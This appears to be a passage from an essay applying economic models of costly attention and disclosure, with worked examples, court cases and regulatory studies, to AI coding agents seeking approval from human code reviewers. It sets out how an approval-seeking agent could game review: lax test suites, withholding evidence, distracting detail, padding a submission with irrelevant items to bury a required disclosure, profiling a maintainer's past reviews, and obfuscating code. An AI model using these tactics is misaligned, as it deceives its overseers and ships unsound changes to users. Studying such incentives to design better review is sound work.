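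Giving the most detail where the decision matters least, and merging the other kinds of change, can help. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of change, worth 3, 1, −1 and −3 if approved, and attention costs the reviewer 0.5 per nat. By symmetry she approves half of all changes, so under Matějka and McKay's choice rule her odds of deciding correctly are e^(stakes/cost).

If the agent states each change's value, she makes the wrong decision on 12 percent of the changes worth 1 or −1 and on only 0.25 percent of the others. Her average loss from mistakes is 0.063 per change. If the agent writes only "approve" or "reject", an "approve" covers changes worth 3 and changes worth 1, so she treats it as worth 2 on average and attends to it accordingly. She then gets 1.8 percent wrong in each group, and her average loss drops to 0.036. The information she takes in rises from 0.50 to 0.60 nats.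 As Bloedel describes, merging makes the receiver attend more closely to medium-stakes cases and give more attention in total.

If attention took twice as much effort, the same labels would raise the average loss from 0.206 to 0.238. The changes worth 1 or −1 would have low stakes relative to the effort of reading about them. Merging them with the others would mostly draw attention away from the changes worth 3 or −3, where her error rate would rise from 5 to 12 percent. Bloedel and Segal find more generally that the best disclosure tends to be more informative when attention takes more effort. In the teacher's case, by contrast, full disclosure is best when learning is easy and stops being best as it gets harder. A sender who knows only that the reviewer is short of attention therefore can't tell whether to say more or less.

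The sender also cannot always just name the right action. That would be enough in the standard theory of persuasion, but here the receiver sometimes ignores the recommendation. If the sender also recommended "approve" for many borderline changes, the recommendation would be worth so little on average that she would have less reason to notice it.

The sender must also commit to the policy in advance, even though the two sides agree about every decision. A sender who has already seen a change worth 1, and who worries that the reviewer will skim, would like to describe it as worth 3. The reviewer would expect this and discount what she reads. Bloedel and Segal show that without commitment the sender can convey at most whether the value is positive or negative. Conveying only this is better than stating each value in the example with the lower cost of attention, but worse in the example with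 the higher cost.

### Where full disclosure is still best

In the earlier sections, the reviewer had to judge only whether changes were sound or unsound. When there is a single issue like this, an agent that wants her to decide well should show her everything. Bloedel and Segal report the same result for two states, using their own measure of effort. Such an agent can have reason to leave things out only when the reviewer must weigh degrees of quality or several properties at once.

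The benefit of withholding also disappears if the reviewer's attention has a fixed limit and using it takes no effort below that limit. Bloedel and Segal show that full disclosure is then always optimal. She has no reason to save effort, so she uses her capacity the way the sender would want. In theory, then, withholding can help when a reviewer has time to read properly but would rather not, but it doesn't help when she is already using all her capacity.

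That conclusion has little bearing on a person who has to open files one by one to find the relevant ones. Her position is closer to the courtroom model of Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in which the evidence comes in separate pieces. Lipnowski and colleagues cite that paper for examples in which excluding evidence leads to fewer sentencing errors.

A third condition is that the sender ignores the reader's effort. If it gave her effort the same weight she does, they would have the same aim, and the original argument for full disclosure would still hold.

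Sender and reader may also disagree about which issue matters more. *Essays on Strategic Information Transmission* (Hu, 2021) models a principal who relies on an agent to process information on two related issues. They agree about the right action once the facts are known, but not about how much a mistake on each issue matters. For example, a pharmaceutical company's manager may value basic and applied research equally, while her analysts prefer applied research because it promises quicker returns. She may then do better by withholding one data set from them.

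Hu writes that limiting information could never benefit the principal unless the principal and agent rank the issues differently. The teacher's example shows that this isn't true in general, because the teacher and student judge answers by the same standard and differ only over effort. But Hu's model also bears on another remedy, raising the stakes for the reader. Larger penalties for the agent's mistakes help when attention takes very little effort or a great deal, but in between they can leave the principal worse off by drawing the agent's attention to the wrong issue. If a company penalised its code reviewers more heavily for every kind of missed fault, they might look even harder for the faults they already cared about.

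### Whose effort counts

Lipnowski and colleagues list "paternalistic information design" among their paper's keywords, and the term fits the student's case. At κ = 0.8, full disclosure leaves her with an average error of 0.222 and a loss from effort of 0.178, for a total loss of 0.400. Her teacher's better policy reduces the error to 0.138 but raises the loss from effort to 0.361. She gets a better mark, but her total loss rises to 0.499, so she is worse off by her own measure.

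Whenever withholding works, the reader could have done the same thing with the full material and chose not to. So leaving things out can never make her better off by her own standards. The sender can only overrule her judgement of how much effort the decision deserves. Doing this to a student is plainly paternalism, although people sometimes ask for it, for instance by hiring a tutor who won't let them skip the hard parts.

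A code reviewer's position is different because most of the harm from a bad merge falls on the software's users. When she saves herself effort by reading less carefully, she puts them at greater risk. Getting her to read more carefully than she would choose to is therefore closer to an employer's ordinary supervision of work done for others, and the objection that she knows her own interests best is much weaker.

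A stronger objection is that an AI agent trimming its own pull request takes over part of the reviewer's judgement about what she needs, and she can't easily check that it shares her aims. By contrast, the teacher's authority over lessons is public, and his student knows his policy. A sender that wants approval can use both omission and detail to get it, and its submission might look the same to the reviewer as a well-meaning sender's.

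It would be safer for the reviewer's organisation to set the policy, and the organisation could also keep the omitted material. In these models, anything the reviewer can consult before deciding counts as disclosed, so moving the material to an appendix would not have the intended effect on her. But the sender does not need to destroy it or hide it from everyone else. A second person, or the same reviewer after the decision, could read the full record and check whether the omissions were honest.

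## When the sender wants approval: why the default matters

When an agent wants approval regardless of the quality of its work, a reviewer's default largely determines how easy a target she is if she reads little. If she rejects unread changes, the agent has to get her attention before it can get her approval, but if she approves them, it benefits when she doesn't look.

The simplest model of limited attention is enough to show this. Suppose the reviewer either reads and understands all of the agent's evidence, which lowers her payoff by a fixed amount, or reads none of it. As before, a good merge is worth 1 to her, a bad one −1 and a rejection 0.

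### A reviewer who rejects by default

At a prior of 0.3, the reviewer rejects changes she hasn't read. When reading was free, the test suite got 60 of the agent's 100 changes approved. If opening the results takes any effort, the same test suite gives her no reason to open them.

Now suppose reading reduces her payoff by 0.05. If the suite passes all 30 sound changes in every 100 and n unsound ones, reading gains her (30 − n)/100 per change before that reduction, so she reads only if n is at most 25. The agent has to tighten the suite, and approvals fall from 60 to 55. A pass now raises her belief that the change is sound to 30/55, or 0.545, instead of leaving her indifferent.

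Each 0.01 increase in the reading cost means the agent gets one fewer approval per hundred changes. At a cost of 0.3 the agent must reveal the truth about every change, and above that no evidence is worth the reviewer's time, so she approves nothing.

The reviewer is no better off when reading takes 0.05 in effort than when it takes none, because she gains 0.05 from the stricter suite and loses the same amount to reading. The software's users do benefit, because they get 25 unsound changes instead of 30.

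### A reviewer who approves by default

With a prior of 0.7, she earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per change by approving everything unread. If the agent disclosed the truth about every change and she read it, she would approve only the 70 percent that are sound and earn 0.7 per change, so reading would add 0.3. If the effort of reading reduces her payoff by less than that, she reads and approves 70 percent of changes. If it reduces her payoff by more, she approves all of them, including the 30 percent that are unsound.

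| Cost of reading | Prior 0.3, agent chooses the suite: approved per 100 | Unsound among those | Prior 0.7, agent must disclose everything: approved per 100 | Unsound among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 25 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 15 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 5 | 70 | 0 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 30 |

The right-hand columns show the case where the agent is forced to disclose. If the agent could choose what to disclose, it would show the reviewer nothing useful, and she would approve everything even if reading took no effort. So with this default, her inattention helps the agent only by undoing a disclosure requirement.

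The default in this sense depends on the reviewer's beliefs and stakes, so a formal rule may not change it. Suppose a company treats any unopened change as rejected. An agent facing a reviewer with a prior of 0.7 can attach a test suite that every change passes. The reviewer opens the results at a cost of 0.05, learns nothing, and approves, because approving earns her 0.35 and rejecting earns her nothing.

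Raising the loss from a bad merge has a larger effect. If the loss were 9 instead of 1, she would approve only if she thought the change was at least 90% likely to be sound, so at a prior of 0.7 she would reject by default. If reading lowers her payoff by 0.05, the agent's best suite then passes the 70 sound changes and only about 7 of the 30 unsound ones.

Trust reduces the agent's incentive to provide useful evidence, as it did in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Once a run of good merges has raised a maintainer's prior from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent no longer gains from giving her evidence worth reading.

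### Partial attention

Real readers skim, which the all-or-nothing model leaves out but Bloedel and Segal's model allows. Besides the well-meaning sender, Bloedel and Segal study one that cares only about approval, such as a seller advertising a good at a fixed price.

When there are only two states, such as sound and unsound, the sender again provides more information than it would if attention were free. Suppose 30 of every 100 changes are sound and attention costs 0.1 per nat. The sender's best suite that passes every sound change then also passes about 17 of the 70 unsound ones, compared with 30 when attention is free. The reviewer approves about 43 changes in 100, fewer than the 47 that pass, because she sometimes fails to register a pass.

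Unlike the reviewer who must read all or nothing, this one gains about 0.06 per change after subtracting her effort. If a pass meant little, she would skim and miss more passes, and each miss would lose the agent an approval, so the agent has to make a pass well worth noticing. In *Stealth Startups, Clauses, and Add-ons*, Linhares and Monte (2023) summarise a similar result by the economist Dong Wei, in which a little inattention is good for the receiver because it commits her to ignoring a sender who offers no more than he would to a fully attentive reader.

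### Detail that distracts

With more than two states, the sender can also gain from the receiver's mistakes. Bloedel and Segal's abstract for a seminar at Caltech's Center for Social Information Sciences describes a sender who distracts the receiver with detailed information about the states in which the two want different actions. If the sender is an agent that always wants approval, those are the states in which the change is bad.

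An agent can gain from describing its bad work precisely, odd as that seems. Suppose the prior is still 0.3, but unsound changes come in two equally common kinds, worth −0.5 and −1.5 if approved, so they average −1 as before. Each nat of attention reduces the reviewer's payoff by 0.3. If the agent labels every change only "sound" or "unsound", the reviewer approves 1.4 percent of the unsound ones by mistake. If it also states how bad each unsound change is, she approves 7.7 percent of the milder kind and 0.3 percent of the worse kind.

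Little is at stake in the milder unsound changes, so the reviewer takes less care to tell them from sound ones. She takes more care over the worse ones, but she was already catching nearly all of those. Out of 100 changes, she now approves 2.8 unsound ones, up from 1.0, and 30.5 in total, up from 28.5.

Before subtracting effort, the reviewer's average payoff falls only from 0.266 to 0.263, because most of the extra bad merges are mild. The damage would be larger if many mildly bad merges added up to something serious, as they might in a code base that many agents contribute to.

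The agent has no reason to give the same detail about its good changes. If it said that a change was only slightly good, the reviewer might skim it and reject it by mistake. Dall'Ara reports that the best policy in Bloedel and Segal's model is an *upper censorship*, which reveals each state below some threshold and uses a single message for all the states above it. In Bloedel's summary for general readers, the equivalent is a retailer whose detailed product information makes a distracted customer more likely to buy something of low quality.

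Both of this sender's motives help explain why it tends to disclose more when reading takes the reviewer more effort. It must offer more to get her to read, and describing the bad states separately also gives her more information. A full and accurate report is therefore weak evidence that the sender wants her to decide well. A sender that does want this may give her a less detailed report, as in the previous section.

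### Reviewers the sender cannot see into

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows what the reviewer believes and how much she minds reading. Dall'Ara's model, first circulated in 2024 and revised in March 2026, drops that assumption. Quality lies between 0 and 1, and the receiver approves if she expects it to exceed a personal cutoff. The sender knows neither her cutoff nor how much she minds reading. If she fails to take in the message, she acts on her prior belief.

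The sender's choice of message therefore affects both whether the reviewer reads it, which Dall'Ara calls the *extensive margin*, and what she does after reading, the *intensive margin*. More informative messages lead her to put in more effort.

In an appendix, Dall'Ara treats the case in which the sender does know the reviewer, and the default again decides the outcome. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. A reviewer with a cutoff of 0.4 approves by default, and the sender does best to reveal nothing. A reviewer with a cutoff of 0.6 rejects by default. If reading takes her no effort, the sender reveals the quality of the worst 20 percent of changes and describes all the others as "above 0.2". Those others average 0.6, which meets her cutoff, so she approves 80 percent of all changes. If the effort of reading lowers her payoff by 0.02, the sender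 has to raise the threshold from 0.2 to about 0.25, and she approves 75 percent.

Merging good changes can be the sender's best policy even when reading takes no effort. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, study when this is the case. Dall'Ara shows that the policy remains best when reading takes effort, if the reviewers' cutoffs cluster around a single peak. If reading takes a little effort, the threshold rises, so the sender reveals more of the bad states and merges fewer of them with the good.

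Information is worth most to a reviewer whose cutoff is close to the average quality. Reviewers whose cutoffs are far above or below the average already know what they will do, so they don't read. A sender facing a mixed team therefore has some non-readers who approve everything and others who reject everything.

Evidence aimed at sceptics can also reach reviewers who would approve without reading it, which the agent would rather avoid. In the example, a reviewer with a cutoff of 0.4, for whom reading takes the same effort, would read the messages designed for the reviewer with a cutoff of 0.6, because they are worth about 0.07 to her. Her approval rate would fall from 100 percent to 75 percent.

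Asking reviewers about themselves would not solve the sender's problem. Dall'Ara proves that a single report given to everyone can produce the same reading and decisions as a menu of reports from which each reviewer picks by stating her type. The theorem doesn't cover a sender that can work out a reviewer's type without asking her. An agent with access to a maintainer's past reviews might be able to tell whether her cutoff is 0.4 or 0.6. It could then show her nothing if it is 0.4, and just enough to win her approval if it is 0.6.

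The model assumes that a given level of effort is equally burdensome for the reader whatever the sender provides, which limits how far it extends to long submissions. Dall'Ara concedes that information and effort may stop reinforcing each other when readers are overloaded.

### When the sender chooses how hard it is to learn

In Linhares and Monte's model, the sender controls only how much effort the reviewer needs to learn each nat of information, not what the evidence shows. It can raise that effort, for example, by restricting access, leaving her less time or burying her in irrelevant data. She then learns whatever she finds worth the effort, according to the choice rule described earlier.

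With equal stakes, the sender always does best by making investigation either as easy or as hard as it can. At a prior of 0.3, the reviewer approves 30 outputs in 100 when investigation is free but only about 21 when it costs 0.6 per nat, so the sender makes investigation as easy as it can. At a prior of 0.7, the sender makes investigation as hard as it can, because approvals rise with the cost. They go from 70 in 100 when investigation is free to 100 in 100 at about 1.18 per nat, where the reviewer stops investigating.

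Linhares and Monte apply this to start-ups that operate in secret. If investors are already optimistic enough to invest, a founder who is unsure of her own product does best to tell them nothing. Their example is CNEX Lab, a semiconductor company that raised more than $38 million in under five years with a one-line website. But secrecy has other uses. Founders most often justify it by saying that their technology is disruptive, and the example doesn't show why CNEX Lab was secretive.

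Moderate difficulty can be best when the reviewer loses less from a wrong approval than she gains from a right one. The paper's example is a customer who gains 2 from buying a better product than the one she knows and loses 1 from buying a worse one. She will buy if she believes the chance that it is better is at least one third, but she starts out believing it is only one quarter, so by default she doesn't buy.

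| Cost per nat of investigating | Share of customers who buy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 28.3% |
| 1.44 | 25% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3.78 or more | 0 |

When checking is only slightly difficult, the customer saves effort by accepting more wrong purchases, because they hurt her relatively little. As checking gets harder, finding good reasons to buy takes more effort than it is worth, and she defaults to not buying. Linhares and Monte prove that a sender who always prefers the same action does best with an intermediate level of difficulty only when the receiver is like this customer, whom they call "gullible". Her default is the action the sender doesn't want, but she needs less than even odds to switch.

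The seller gains only modestly, going from 25 sales in 100 to 28. It could reach 75 if it could design the evidence and commit to that design, and if reading took no effort. Linhares and Monte prove that controlling the difficulty of investigating never benefits a sender more than designing the evidence would. The customer loses much more than the seller gains. Her payoff, after subtracting her effort, is 0.16 at the difficulty the seller prefers, compared with 0.5 if investigating takes no effort.

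She would be better off if bad purchases hurt her more. With a loss of 2 instead of 1, the stakes become equal, the seller makes investigation free, and her payoff returns to 0.5. Linhares and Monte suggest that the smaller loss might come from a recycling scheme that refunds part of it, so removing the scheme would help the customers it was meant to protect. Easy rollback could have a similar effect in code review. If a maintainer can undo a bad merge in a minute, she has less to lose from approving it, and an agent might gain from making its changes somewhat hard to check. But rollback also reduces the damage from mistakes she would have made anyway, and that benefit could easily outweigh the harm from less checkable changes.

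The sender in this model sets the difficulty before it knows the quality. Linhares and Monte adopt that timing because otherwise the difficulty itself would give information about the quality. If an agent wrote obscurely only about changes it knew to be bad, a reviewer who noticed the pattern could reject obscure changes without reading them.

### Reading the report and checking the work

In Linhares and Monte's model, the reviewer can learn only by investigating, so a sender facing rejection by default usually wants the investigation to be easy. This incentive changes if the sender also supplies evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) studies a receiver who understands the sender's evidence without effort and can then make an effort to learn more.

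With the usual payoffs and a prior of 0.3, a reviewer who cannot check anything herself approves 60 percent of changes. If she can investigate further, and each nat of information lowers her payoff by 1, then by the formula given earlier she investigates after a pass unless her belief is at least 0.73. To keep her from investigating, the agent has to supply a stricter suite, and approvals fall to 41 percent. If each nat lowers her payoff by only 0.5, the agent has to raise her belief to 0.88, and approvals fall to 34 percent.

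A reviewer may never investigate for herself, but being able to do so easily can get her better evidence from the sender. However, Matysková and Montes find that the threat of her learning elsewhere hurts the sender but can leave the reviewer worse off too.

Even when the reviewer rejects by default, an agent still gains approvals when its work is hard to check, though it loses them when its report is hard to read. An agent that wants approval would therefore benefit from attaching a clear description and readable test results to code that is hard to follow. However, an agent that is simply better at writing descriptions than code could produce the same kind of pull request.

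## Volume: hiding a required disclosure among irrelevant items

If a reviewer approves by default, the agent does best by showing her nothing. A disclosure rule can prevent this, for instance by requiring every pull request to list the tests the agent switched off. But such rules usually set a minimum for how much must be disclosed and no maximum, so the agent can hide the one test that matters among two hundred irrelevant entries.

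*Information overload* occurs when additional information leaves the reader knowing less. Length alone doesn't cause it. A 600-page manual does not overload someone who can find the right page in the index, but a much shorter document might if nothing marks the line that matters. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, notes that Simon's "poverty of attention" only forces people to allocate their attention, whereas overload also makes them allocate it badly. In Persson's model, overloaded readers process less information when they receive more, and they end up worse off.

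### Many senders competing for one reader

Persson starts from Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which understanding takes effort from both the sender and the reader, and adds more senders. Each wants approval for a different proposal. In the *selection stage*, the reader finds out which proposals deserve attention. In the *deliberation stage*, she studies the ones she picked. Her attention for deliberation is fixed, so giving more to one proposal leaves less for the others.

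This already gives each sender a stake in how much of the reader's attention the others take. When a rival draws her attention away from a proposal, its sender loses if the reader would reject it unread, but gains if she would approve it unread, because she is then less likely to discover a flaw. An agent whose work a maintainer would approve unread therefore benefits when other agents keep her busy.

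Overload arises in the selection stage, where the reader chooses two proposals to study. Each sender can pay to send a *cue*, a short and verifiable notice of how promising its proposal is, and reading a cue takes the reader effort. There are a few good proposals and an unlimited supply of poor ones, and she would reject any proposal she had not read. Persson then asks what happens as cues become cheaper to send.

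When cues are very expensive, nobody sends any. As the price falls, some senders with good proposals find it worthwhile. The reader doesn't need to read their cues, because only senders with good proposals pay for them. She gains until she has two good proposals, and more make no difference. When cues become cheaper still, senders with poor proposals join in. Now she has to read cues to tell the proposals apart, and she does worse as the price drops further. When cues are almost free, poor proposals far outnumber good ones. She gives up reading cues, picks two proposals at random and almost certainly gets poor ones.

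Suppose a reader checks cues in random order, looking for one of 4 good proposals. If there are 20 proposals in total, she finds a good one after 4.2 cues on average. If there are 1,000, it takes her about 200. If she thinks a good proposal is worth the effort of reading 50 cues, she will search in the first case but not in the second.

None of the senders intended this. Each ignores how its own cue makes the reader's task harder. Persson points out that someone acting for all the senders would send cues for only two good proposals. She also shows that if senders could pay to improve their proposals, none would do so once cues were nearly free, because the overloaded reader could no longer pick out the better ones. A maintainer who receives changes from many unrelated agents could face this problem even if every agent described its work honestly.

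One of Persson's examples is a Swedish retirement savings plan that invited people to choose five funds out of 456. A third of them made no choice, and their savings went into a default fund. Persson thinks overload is the likely reason, although some savers may have trusted the default.

### One sender with a duty to disclose

In the second version of the model, a single sender deliberately overloads the reader. The sender's one proposal has many aspects, and the reader doesn't know which ones affect its value to her. For simplicity, Persson assumes that one aspect is relevant, that there is no limit on the number of irrelevant ones, and that the reader can study at most two.

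As in the earlier models, a sender whose reader approves by default prefers to send no cues. If a law obliges it to send the relevant cue, and extra cues take little effort to send, the sender adds irrelevant ones until the reader's chance of picking out the relevant one is too small for her to try. She then buys the product, as she would have without the law.

Persson's examples come mostly from consumer finance. An analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest American banks found that the median disclosure statement was 111 pages long, and no bank put the key fees on one page. Britain's Office of Fair Trading warned that credit card companies could create "noise" by increasing the quantity and complexity of information. Neither example proves that firms meant to hide information, because a bank's lawyers might write 111 pages out of caution. Persson also argues that a firm required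 to explain its product clearly may complicate the product itself.

### Twenty items or two hundred

Applied to a reviewer, the argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can check only k items.
2. The sender sets the total number of items, n.
3. Nobody can sort the items without reading them.
4. The default is approval.

Suppose a submission must include one material item, and the reviewer can check only k of its n items, chosen at random. The reviewer then finds the material item with probability k/n, which the sender can make as small as it likes by adding irrelevant items.

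Suppose the reviewer reads 10 items at random. Unsound work contains one material item, which reveals the problem to anyone who reads it, and sound work contains none. Her payoff is 1 for approving sound work, −3 for approving unsound work and 0 for rejecting. She therefore approves only if she thinks the work is unsound with probability at most 1/4. The agent chooses n before it knows whether the work is sound, and the reviewer knows n.

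| Items submitted | Chance of finding the material item | Approved if 20% of work is unsound | Her payoff | Approved if 30% of work is unsound | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 20 | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.25 |
| 45 | 22% | 96% | 0.33 | 93% | 0 |
| 200 | 5% | 99% | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

When 20 percent of work is unsound, the reviewer would approve all of it unread, so the fourth premise holds. Increasing the number of items from 20 to 200 raises the approval rate from 90 to 99 percent. She reads ten items in both cases but learns much less from them when there are 200. Reading improves her payoff over approving everything unread by 0.30 at 20 items and by only 0.03 at 200.

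When the work has a 30 percent chance of being unsound, the reviewer would reject it unread. If it has 20 items and she finds ten of them clean, that chance falls to 18 percent and she approves. If it has 200 items, ten clean ones lower the chance only to 29 percent, which is still above her limit of one in four. She then rejects everything, so the agent loses all its approvals by padding the work.

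In that case, the agent does best with 45 items, where a clean reading leaves the chance at exactly one in four. Its approval rate is then 93 percent, which by Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument is also the most it could achieve with any test suite. Padding works the same way as the lax suite, and at 45 items it also leaves the reviewer with no gain.

So some padding can benefit whoever adds it even when the reviewer rejects by default, which doesn't happen in Persson's model. The results differ because each harmless item in the example makes the reviewer think it slightly less likely that the work is unsound. In Persson's model, a reader who examines an irrelevant aspect learns nothing about the proposal and keeps her default.

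### Testing the premises

Persson's result holds for any limit k on the number of items the reader can study, as long as there are enough irrelevant ones. Adding reviewers raises k, but an agent can probably generate another thousand items with less effort than a team needs to read them.

Some reviewers have no fixed limit but dislike the effort of reading. They might read all of a short submission and none of a very long one, which suits the agent even better if they approve by default. Suppose that reading the ten items lowers a reviewer's payoff by 0.05. When 20 percent of work is unsound, reading is no longer worthwhile for submissions of more than 120 items, so she approves them all unread. When 30 percent is unsound, she rejects submissions of more than 36 items without opening them, so the agent has to stop at 36 items instead of 45.

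The second premise, that the sender sets n, fails when someone else limits the length or when extra items take much effort to produce. Persson's single sender floods the reader only as the effort needed to produce a cue approaches zero. Producing text with a language model takes very little effort, but extra code can introduce new faults. If each item independently had a one in twenty chance of being faulty, a reviewer who checked ten would find a fault about 40 percent of the time, whether the agent submitted 20 items or 2,000. Volume therefore hides one particular bad item much better than it hides faults spread throughout the submission.

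Sorting weakens the argument but doesn't always defeat it. Suppose a search tool flags the material item 80 percent of the time and each harmless item 5 percent of the time. With 200 items, the tool flags about ten harmless ones, so a reviewer who reads ten flagged items finds the material one roughly 70 percent of the time, up from 5 percent without the tool. But if the agent submits 2,000 items, the tool flags about 100 harmless ones and her chance falls to 8 percent. The number of items would stop mattering only if the tool raised hardly any false alarms or a rule fixed where the material item must appear.

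Sorting also takes effort, contrary to the assumption of free disposal. Newswise's *Irrelevant Information Interferes with Making Decisions, New Research Reveals* describes an experiment in which the behavioural economist Ian Chadd tested that assumption in 222 sessions of more than 40 questions each. People often chose badly when they saw irrelevant information or options they could not have, and they did worst when they saw both. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, review older psychological work in which people learned to predict an outcome from several cues. Irrelevant cues made them rely less on the relevant ones, and some people learned over time to use cues that predicted nothing. In those studies, irrelevant material weakened the effect of relevant material that people had seen, in addition to taking up reading time. The calculation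 with n and k leaves this out because it assumes that the reviewer always recognises the material item once she reads it.

How much volume the agent can use depends mostly on the fourth premise, the reviewer's default. If the default is approval, more volume always helps, but if it is rejection, volume helps up to a point and then ruins the agent's chances. The agent may not know which kind of reviewer it faces. A reviewer who thinks 24 percent of work is unsound will approve 200 items after finding no problems in what they read, while one who thinks 30 percent is unsound will reject them.

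### Volume as a warning

The reviewer could counter padding by treating length as a bad sign. If only agents with something to hide submitted 200 items, she could reject every long submission without reading it. Agents with sound work would then keep their submissions short, so padding would show that an agent had something to hide. Similarly, when an agent can prove that its change is sound, the reviewer takes silence as an admission that it is not.

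How the reviewer should treat long submissions depends on how long sound work usually is. In the earlier case, where 20 percent of work is unsound, suppose that every unsound submission has 200 items. If at least 71 percent of sound submissions are equally long, the reviewer still does best to approve a long submission when her reading turns up no problems. If the share is lower, she does better to reject all long submissions. When half of the sound work is long, rejecting them gives her an average of 0.40 per submission, compared with 0.23 if she approves those that read clean, but she also turns away half of the sound work.

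Sound work can be long because the task is large or because rules require it to be. An agent that must document every file it touched will submit a long record whether or not anything went wrong. The reviewer also learns nothing from volume if the sender pads the submission before knowing how good the work is, as in the worked example.

A reader may also fail to draw the inference even when it is sound. In Hirshleifer and colleagues' model, some of the audience overlook what a sender discloses, and some overlook what its silence means. The second group makes the audience too optimistic on average. People also divide their attention between subjects, so a disclosure about one can distract them from a disclosure, or an informative silence, about another. Requiring more disclosure can therefore make beliefs less accurate.

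Hirshleifer and colleagues cite salad dressing as evidence that people are not sceptical enough. Before American law made fat content compulsory on labels, mostly low-fat brands printed it. Fattier dressings lost market share once the labels were compulsory, so at least some shoppers had not inferred that dressings without this information were fatty. This is evidence about silence, and people might be more suspicious of bulk because they can see it. But in a more relevant experiment, the laboratory game in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to tell the truth but could choose how complicated to make their reports. They chose complicated reports more than half the time and benefited from doing so.

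Scepticism makes a large difference in the worked example. Suppose 30 percent of work is unsound and the agent submits 200 items. The rational reviewer rejects everything. A reviewer who treats ten clean items as proof that the other 190 are clean approves 98.5 percent, including nearly all of the unsound work. She loses 0.155 per submission on average, so she would do better to reject everything unread.

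### Shareholders and trivial facts

American courts dealt with the same problem earlier. In 1969 the shareholders of TSC Industries voted on a sale of the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned 34 percent of TSC's voting stock. A shareholder named Northway sued, claiming that the statement the two companies sent to voters had left out material facts. An appeals court agreed and defined a material fact as any that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

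The U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc., et al. v. Northway, Inc* (1976) rejected that definition as too broad. The Court reasoned that if companies faced heavy liability for leaving out minor facts, fearful managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider it important in deciding how to vote. As the Court also put it, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. The Court repeated the standard in 1988, according to *The Loneliness of Making the Materiality Decision* (2021), a post for company lawyers by the law firm Perkins Coie.

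This is broader than the meaning of "material item" used here, because it can include facts that would not have changed the vote. It can also be hard to apply. One disputed omission was a bank's opinion that warrants included in the payment were worth about $3.50 each, not their market price of $5.25. The appeals court calculated that this cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22 percent to 2 percent. The companies replied that the premium was still 14 percent at the prices when they set the terms. The U.S. Supreme Court left the question for a trial.

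The Court predicted that managers would over-disclose to avoid lawsuits, not to conceal anything, because they could be sued for omitting information but not for adding trivial items. It cited no evidence that this had happened. Its remedy was to narrow what companies must disclose. This helps with managers who fear lawsuits, but it does not stop a company from burying a fact, because the ruling put no limit on what a company may add.

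### Regulators and their comment files

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes a system in which both motives operate. When an American agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposes a rule, anyone may send comments of any length, and the agency must consider them all. Wagner uses *information capture* to mean gaining control over the outcome through excessive information, deliberately or not. She traces it to *filter failure*, meaning that the law doesn't require senders to select and condense what they send, so the reader has to do the sorting.

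Court rulings encourage long submissions. A party generally cannot challenge a rule in court on grounds it did not raise in its comments, and courts tend to disregard vague comments. A careful lawyer therefore raises every conceivable objection, with full documentation. The agency risks losing in court if it leaves a significant comment unanswered, so it writes at length too. One appeals court, faced with a record of more than ten thousand pages, called it "a sump". Even honest participants have good reason to write at length, so the length of a comment is weak evidence of whether its sender is hiding anything.

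Some firms overload regulators on purpose. Wagner quotes advice from the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam, who had described more than thirty years earlier how firms can use the regulatory process. They wrote that a firm that benefits from delay can send the agency more information than it can absorb. If the agency asks for a damaging document that the firm cannot legally withhold, they wrote, the best tactic is to "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material". Persson's single sender behaves the same way, though the advice is not evidence of how often firms follow it or how often it succeeds.

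Wagner and two colleagues studied EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants and found that industry supplied more than 76 percent of the comments and took part in every rule. Public interest groups and state and local regulators together supplied about 5 percent and took part in fewer than half. Between the proposed and final versions, the agency made on average more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it. These figures fit Wagner's account but don't establish it. Firms have more money at stake and know more about their own plants, so they might write more and win more even if every comment were brief and relevant. Wagner describes the evidence on participation as consistent with information capture and notes that the studies do not establish its cause.

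Her mechanism also differs from the one in the worked example; agency staff do not approve by default whatever they have no time to read. A flood of comments influences them because each detailed comment carries a threat of litigation and because the volume drives away other readers. Groups with little money stop taking part when they can no longer afford to study the record, so the agency loses opponents who would have pointed out what mattered. A long submission can do similar damage when a reviewer relies on others to read it too, as an open-source maintainer may. If volunteers stop reading, the maintainer loses the people most likely to tell her which of the 200 items to open.

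Wagner proposes, among other reforms, that courts respond to this loss of readers. Judges would defer to an agency when a broad range of groups had taken part throughout. They would be sceptical of a rule that one side had dominated from start to finish, especially if the challenger had lacked the money or expertise to take part. The court would then judge who had managed to examine the record, which is easier to establish than whether someone had padded it.

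## Complexity: making each item harder to understand

Volume makes the important item hard for a reviewer to find, and complexity can keep her from understanding and using it once she has found it. That difficulty can come from the subject, from the report, or from changes to what the report describes.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Some complexity gives reviewers information they need. If a change alters how a program handles two payments that arrive at the same moment, an accurate description has to explain the order in which the program locks each account. *Obfuscation* makes a report harder to understand without changing the thing reported, as when an agent describes the same change in undefined abbreviations. *Complexification* makes the thing itself more complicated. For example, an agent could spread one permission check over six files, so that even a clear description of it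 would be hard to understand.

These definitions don't mention motive. A careless writer can obfuscate without meaning to.

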